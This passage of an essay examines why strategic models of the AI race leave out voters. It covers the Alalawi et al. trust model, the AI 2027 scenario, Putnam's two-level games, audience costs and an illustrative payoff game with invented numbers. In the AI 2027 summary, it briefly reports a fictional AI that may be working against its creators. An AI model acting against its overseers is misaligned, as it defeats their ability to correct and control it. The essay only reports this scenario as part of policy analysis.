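One group of models does include choices by ordinary people. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, AI creators and regulators with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best choice. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system. Creators decide whether to follow safety rules, which costs them money, and regulators decide whether to pay the cost of enforcing those rules.

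A creator gains by following the rules only if the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of compliance. If half the users adopt and half the regulators enforce, the penalty must be more than four times that cost.

In the basic version of the model, regulators always do better by not enforcing, because enforcement costs them money and they receive funding whenever people adopt AI, whether or not they did their job. Alalawi and colleagues find two possible remedies. Governments can reward regulators who catch unsafe creators, or users can refuse to adopt AI when the regulator has a bad reputation, which cuts off the regulator's funding. The second remedy works only if regulation isn't too expensive.

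Users who punish a bad regulator are the nearest thing to voters in any of these models, but they can only decline the product, as the QuitGPT campaign asked ChatGPT subscribers to do in 2026. A user who declines gets a payoff of zero, which assumes that unsafe AI can't hurt anyone who doesn't use it. That assumption is reasonable for a bad medical chatbot but wrong for an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. A person worried about such a weapon has little reason to think that canceling a subscription will protect her.

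The model also has no elections. Governments can reward regulators, but they aren't players, and nothing users do can replace them.

### What approval ratings change in *AI 2027*

A fictional scenario can include voters without modeling them mathematically. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might race a Chinese rival to superintelligence. The public appears several times, starting with a 10,000-person protest in Washington in late 2026.

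In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a net approval rating of −35% by July 2027, with 25% of people approving and 60% disapproving. The White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular and responds with job training programs and unemployment insurance. It also points to the booming stock market, then concentrates on beating China, so public disapproval doesn't slow the race.

In the AI 2027 scenario, public opinion has more effect in October, after a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against its creators. Congress issues subpoenas, many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name it the country's most important problem. The government, which also fears the company's growing power, sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The government considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees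 protest.

The committee then has to decide whether to keep using the suspect AI. It hears arguments about how strong the evidence is and about the Chinese project, which is only two months behind. Nobody argues that voters want the project stopped. The story splits here into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the company builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which happens to use its power mostly well.

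In this story, voters help put government officials in the room where the decision is made, but have no say in the decision itself. OpenBrain's employees achieve something more specific, since their protests save the chief executive's job. OpenAI's real employees seem to have had similar influence over Greg Brockman's political donations in 2026.

The story is pessimistic about voters because they have so little time to act and officials fear China so much, not because voters are indifferent. If anything, its voters are more concerned about AI than pollsters had found by mid-2026, when hardly any voters named AI as the country's biggest issue.

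### How rare the exceptions are

A few prominent works could be unrepresentative, and a newer or less famous model might include voters. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues reviewed other recent models of the race between states and listed domestic politics among the things that future work could add. This is the most direct evidence that models with voters are still unusual.

The closest recent model with a mass public is *Polarization by Design* (2025). Policy in the model depends on majority support, and the paper considers what happens when AI makes persuasion easier. But elites shape public opinion to get the majority they need. If two elites compete, each has a reason to push opinion into a position that the other would find harder to reverse. The model has no race to build AI, and the public is something that elites act on rather than a limit on what they can do.

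One could probably connect that model to a model of an AI race, and someone may already have done something similar in a field that AI researchers seldom read. So it's safer to say that race models rarely include voters than to say that they never do.

### Reasons the researchers give

The reason researchers state most openly is simplicity. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements, including different levels of enmity between teams, and conclude that their simple model "is enough to gain useful insights". Roussel and colleagues warn that additions can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable.

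Keeping the equations solvable is a good reason to leave out an electorate with its own strategies, but a weaker reason to leave out voters altogether. Alalawi and colleagues analyzed a model with three kinds of players, and representing voters' influence as a legal minimum for safety would add only a number, like enmity, instead of another player. Political events in 2025 and 2026 don't change this reason, because they didn't make the equations easier to solve.

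Roussel and colleagues also state that they "treat nations themselves as rational actors." They know this is a simplification. They write that many smaller games go on inside each country, and that an American governing party is playing one to keep the presidency. They expect such games to favor short-term decisions that may go against the nation's long-term interest. They thus treat elections as a reason a country might fail to act sensibly, and don't consider that voters might restrain a government that wants to race.

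Race models treat a state as one actor, as do theories of nuclear strategy, where this often made sense. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this could lead to an unintended war. He kept the decision secret, so voters could hardly have punished him for it.

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, sell them to the public and need land and electricity from local communities. In 2025 and 2026, the White House, the Senate, state legislatures and local voters pushed for different AI policies. A strategic model that gives the United States a single preference can't represent these disagreements.

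However, these disputes were mostly about state powers, children, electricity and safety paperwork. The models are about whether to deploy a dangerous system before a rival does, or whether to sabotage the rival's project. A president could make those decisions quickly and in secret, and there is no evidence yet that voters would influence them much. The single-actor assumption has held up much better for a secret military program than for the ordinary politics of AI.

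### Reasons that others infer

Some likely reasons don't appear in the papers, so the case for them rests on the circumstances in which people wrote.

Voters used to pay AI little attention. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* calls AI policy "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election, but predicts it will be the most important issue in 2028. In December 2025, Niquette and Cook's *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* still described voters as only starting to express doubts. Anyone who designed a model of the AI race in 2013 or 2022 had no electoral fight over AI to include.

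This reason has weakened the most since then. Data centers became a campaign issue in 2026, but frontier models still seem to have decided few votes. Low salience also can't explain why Roussel and colleagues left elections out in 2026, since they had read the polls and mentioned the election cycle.

Another possibility is that people who write about AI races know AI companies and government officials better than they know voters. The critic SE Gyges, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, says that from further away, the disagreement in the scenario looks like "jockeying for minor changes to OpenAI's bureaucracy". Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, once ran Google. Dozens of experts on AI governance and technical work gave feedback on *AI 2027*.

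How much these writers say about the public depends more on the form of their work than on their closeness to companies. The former OpenAI researcher's team included protests, approval ratings and angry legislators in its scenario, while Armstrong and colleagues, who wrote at a university institute, included none of these. A storyteller can mention an unhappy public in a sentence, but someone building a mathematical model has to specify what that public does.

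The intended audience may explain the omission of voters better than the writers' careers do. Advice about treaties or deterrence is useful to the small number of officials who could act on it. Rodriguez and Cox note that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Gyges complains that readers took it mainly as a warning about competition with China and cites Vance's interview about it as an example. Writing for officials would explain why such works address governments, but this is a guess about motives, and the events of 2025 and 2026 are not evidence for or against it.

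Speed is the strongest of the inferred reasons for leaving voters out. Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses only once, as does each of the two states in Roussel and colleagues' model, so neither model leaves time for a vote. In *AI 2027*, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best humans at every cognitive task in December, and that year has no regular congressional or presidential election. California's replacement for SB 1047 took effect 15 months after Newsom vetoed the original bill, and Congress has been slower.

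Voters can matter before an election if politicians anticipate their reaction, as Governor Abbott did on data centers in Texas. But politicians do this only if they believe the next election will still matter. An official who expects superintelligence within nine months may think that losing the AI race would be worse than losing office, or that winning it would make voters forgive everything else.

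The strength of this reason depends on how long the race lasts, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo and colleagues have stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year, not the midpoint of their estimates, and in July 2025 they moved their midpoint for superhuman programmers a year and a half later. A forum post, *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, argues that the decisive period could well fall in the presidential term that starts in 2029. It also argues that the primaries matter most, because every candidate will sound cautious about AI by the general election.

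The team's 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027* would give voters much more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to Rodriguez and Cox, superintelligence arrives in 2040 under this plan. Americans would elect a president at least three times before then, and each new president could keep the agreement or abandon it.

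## What changes when voters are added to a race model

Political scientists have long studied leaders who deal with foreign rivals while answering to people at home. Two of their best-known tools could help add voters to a model of an AI race, though neither was designed for private companies.

### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, interest groups and advisers at another. Once she has a tentative agreement abroad, people at home accept or reject it, and they can't change it without reopening the talks. "Win-set" is Putnam's term for the set of agreements they would accept.

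Suppose the United States and China negotiate over what share of their largest data centers foreign inspectors may visit. The Senate will ratify any treaty that opens at least 60%, and China's leaders will accept up to 80%, so a treaty is possible at any figure in that range. If the Senate instead insists on 85%, no treaty is possible. If it insists on 75%, the president can get a better deal, because she can truthfully say that nothing less would pass. American negotiators made this kind of argument to Panama when they warned that the canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

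In most race models, players break agreements because they gain by cheating. Putnam adds involuntary defection, in which a leader wants to keep a promise but can't get it approved at home. China might therefore refuse to slow down even if it trusted the president's intentions. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese and American citizens were less willing than others to support international governance of AI, which may make approval harder in both countries.

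An international agreement can also help a domestic group that is too weak to win alone. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, President Carter promised to let domestic oil prices rise, and the German chancellor promised to stimulate his economy. Putnam argues that a faction in each government already wanted the policy its government promised, but probably couldn't have achieved it without the deal. American officials who want limits on AI might use a deal with China in the same way.

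But a country doesn't need anyone's ratification to keep racing, so the two-level game better explains how voters could block an agreement to slow down than how they could cause a slowdown. The main exception is what Putnam calls informal ratification. His example is a labor union that withholds its cooperation from an austerity program the government has negotiated. Towns that refuse data centers similarly withhold something the government needs for its AI policy.

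Putnam himself warned that "metaphors are not theories" and expected that solving two-level games mathematically would be hard.

### Punishing a leader who backs down

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which each of two leaders can attack, escalate or give way at any time. A leader who gives way is punished by people at home, and this "audience cost" grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Its threats are also easier to believe, because its leader would be punished at home for bluffing.

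Suppose a president threatens to disable a Chinese data center if work on superintelligence continues there. If American voters would punish her for not following through (an "audience cost"), China has more reason to take the threat seriously, but she would also find it harder to retreat from a dangerous confrontation. If she had promised to win the AI race, audience costs would also discourage her from slowing down. So adding voters to a model this way could make the modeled race more dangerous.

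Audience costs probably don't matter much in practice. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether a leader's actions matched her words. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played a role, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader threatened anything.

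This historical evidence may miss some of the effect. Kenneth Schultz has argued that leaders avoid threats that would be politically damaging to abandon, so the largest audience costs might never appear in the record. Michael Tomz found substantial audience costs in survey experiments, even after accounting for respondents' views on policy. Snyder and Borghard doubt that these results apply to real politics, because a survey draws more attention to the broken threat than news coverage might. Poll questions about punishing members of Congress for a vote on preemption have the same weakness.

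Another experiment, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, found that audience costs are much smaller when a president can point to new information. A president who wanted to abandon a promise to win the AI race would have plenty to point to, such as a serious incident or an alarming test result.

If Snyder and Borghard are right, a model should give more weight to what voters want done about AI than to whether a president keeps her word.

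### How users differ from voters

In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users can push regulators to do their job by refusing to adopt AI, but only if enforcement is cheap. In the paper's simulations, regulators receive 4 units of funding when users adopt AI and nothing when users refuse. Regulators gain by enforcing to keep users' trust when enforcement costs 0.5, but when it costs 5 they are better off losing the funding, unless the government adds a large enough reward for catching unsafe developers.

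Rewards alone can produce a cycle. Regulators enforce the rules to earn the reward, so developers start to comply. With nobody left to catch, the regulators stop paying for enforcement, and unsafe products return. Political attention to AI could follow a similar cycle if legislators lose interest after a few quiet years.

Users who withhold trust differ from voters in several ways:

- **What they control.** A user decides only whether to adopt a product herself. A majority of voters can elect legislators who impose a rule on every developer, including those whose products the voters never use.
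- **How numbers matter.** Each user who leaves costs the developer a little revenue. Voters may have no effect until they are numerous enough to threaten someone's seat.
- **What they give up.** A user who refuses loses a useful product. A voter keeps the product but may have to accept a candidate's positions on taxes or health care.

Someone might use a chatbot every day and still vote for strict rules on the company that makes it. In the model, that person would count only as a user who trusts AI.

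Later papers have extended this approach but don't include elections. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can watch the regulators, which addresses how the public might learn that enforcement is poor. *Trust or Check?* (2026) lets users and developers interact repeatedly and treats trust as a decision to monitor less. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies.

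### An example with invented numbers

A small game illustrates how a political penalty could change such a race. The numbers below are invented and don't estimate anything about real companies.

Two developers each choose Careful or Fast. This table gives one developer's payoff before any political cost:

| Its choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 5 | 2 |

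Without politics, each developer does better by going fast, whatever the other does. So both go fast and each earns 2, although each would earn 3 if both were careful.

Now suppose that going fast can provoke a political response. There is a 0.8 chance that legislators act, a 0.5 chance that their law survives lawsuits and attempts to override it, and a 0.6 chance that the state then enforces it. Enforcement costs the developer 8, through fines or lost business. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 8 = 1.92.

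Going fast gains a developer 2 if its rival is careful (5 instead of 3) and 1 if its rival is fast (2 instead of 1). So if the expected cost of going fast is below 1, both developers go fast. If it is between 1 and 2, one goes fast and the other is careful, though the model doesn't determine which. If it is above 2, both are careful.

| Chance legislators act | Chance the law survives | Chance of enforcement | Expected cost | Who goes fast |
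|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.92 | One developer |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.96 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.16 | Neither |

In the second row, the law's chance of survival has halved, as it might if Congress came close to passing preemption. The race returns even though voters and state legislators haven't changed. In the third row, legislators are slightly more likely to act, and the race ends.

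A law too weak to slow the developers also leaves them worse off than no law. At a cost of 0.96, both still go fast and each expects to earn 1.04, compared with 2 under no law. At a cost of 2.16, both are careful, so neither incurs it and each earns 3. In this example, both would prefer a strong law most and a weak law least. That is one reason a company might sincerely ask for strict rules that also bind its competitors. A developer confident that it would race alone and earn 5 would be less interested in such rules.

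The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of facing one. With these chances, a developer that goes fast has only a 24% chance of being penalized, so to deter it the penalty must be more than four times what it would gain by going fast alone. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 24% chance of one fine has an expected cost of $240,000, which a large company would accept for even a small lead.

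Developers also have more than two options. Roussel and colleagues let states only pause or race, arguing that governments actually decide this way. But a developer can comply with a reporting rule without slowing down much, so a law could change its behavior in ways this game can't represent.

### A rival abroad

Suppose the second developer is in another country and bears no political cost. It goes fast whatever its rival does, because going fast earns it 5 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival also goes fast. The domestic developer faces an expected political cost of 2.16 for going fast, so it would get −0.16 by going fast too and 1 by being careful. It therefore chooses to be careful, and the foreign developer earns 5.

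McGuire has a similar worry when he calls Americans' dislike of AI strategically risky. The worry is reasonable if American voters can slow only American companies. But the result depends on how bad it is to fall behind. If the careful developer's payoff when its rival raced were −1 instead of 1, the domestic developer would still prefer to race, even with 2.16 subtracted from its payoff for doing so. Some of the original race models assume that losing is this bad or worse.

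Slowing down regardless of what the rival does also weakens the domestic side's bargaining position. The foreign developer earns 5 by racing against a careful opponent, so it has no reason to accept an agreement in which both are careful and earn 3. If the domestic law applied only while the foreign developer was careful too, the foreign developer would instead choose between mutual caution, worth 3, and a race, worth 2. It would be careful if it could see and believe this in advance. Putnam's senators could have the same effect by refusing to ratify any limits that don't bind China.

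Assuming that a foreign rival has no domestic politics is probably too simple. Putnam criticized a model by Robert Axelrod partly because it put no domestic constraints on Soviet leaders. Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, but they may still fear unemployment, unrest or a loss of control over AI. In the example, the foreign developer would also be careful if its payoff from going fast fell by more than 2.

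### When voters reward speed

Voters may also want their country to beat China. Suppose they reward politicians for a lead in AI, and the politicians pass part of the reward on to the domestic developer through contracts, faster permits or lighter rules. The reward reduces the net political cost of going fast:

| Reward for going fast | Net political cost | Domestic developer, facing a fast foreign rival |
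|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | Careful |
| 1 | 1.16 | Careful |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | Fast |
| 3 | −0.84 | Fast |

The developer starts racing once the reward exceeds 1.16. Above 2.16, the net political cost becomes negative, and voters are pushing the developer to go faster. Voters could then make a cautious company race. Suppose the company considers a two-sided race so dangerous that it values it at 0.5 instead of 2. Without politics, it would be careful and earn 1. With a net political cost of −0.84, going fast is worth 1.34, so it races.

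The China argument can also restart the race by making legislators less likely to act. If it lowered their chance of acting from 0.9 to 0.4, the expected political penalty for going fast would fall from 2.16 to 0.96. Lowering that chance can remove the penalty but can't turn it into a reward.

Politicians who oppose regulation already use the China argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a hearing on AI that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. She exaggerates, since the moratorium's supporters made the China argument and lost.

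Polls suggest that, at least for now, voters care more about AI safety than about beating China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of respondents called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most registered voters preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. A Republican legislator who fears a primary challenge could still face a different balance of pressures from a Democrat.

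Messages about China may not change these views easily. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment conducted before ChatGPT's release. Reading that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China made little difference to respondents' opinions. Reading that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%. But each person read only one short article, and support for military investment differs from support for regulating companies.

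Voters could also come to favor speed for reasons unrelated to China. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that people who rely on AI at work or as a companion may oppose restraint, though job losses and misuse could lead them to support it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI care more about American leadership in it. If familiarity causes this difference, the political reward for speed could grow as more people use AI.

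### What researchers would have to measure

To apply such a model to real companies, researchers would first have to estimate how much a developer gains by leading and loses by falling behind. Companies have little reason to reveal these gains and losses, which determine the thresholds. Internal documents about why a company delayed or released an AI model would be more informative than its public statements.

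Researchers would also need each developer's own estimate of the chances that legislators pass a law, that it stays in force and that the state enforces it. A company that wrongly believes Congress will override state laws will act as if the political risk were low. Past bills and court cases could help estimate the true chances, but laws on frontier AI are so new that there is almost no record of enforcement.

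If each of the three chances in the first row of the example could be off by even 0.1 in either direction, the expected cost could be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.02. A researcher could then rule out a race in which both developers go fast, but couldn't tell whether one of them would go fast.

Researchers need to measure how much voters would reward politicians for beating China. Polls with separate questions about safety and leadership don't measure how many votes a politician would gain or lose by favoring one over the other. A conjoint experiment could vary candidates' positions on both at once. Researchers would then have to find out how much of any reward reaches developers, and whether a foreign government faces comparable pressure.

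Timing could outweigh all of these. A developer that expects to win before a law takes effect might treat the chance of enforcement as close to zero. The political penalty it expects would then also be close to zero, however angry voters were.
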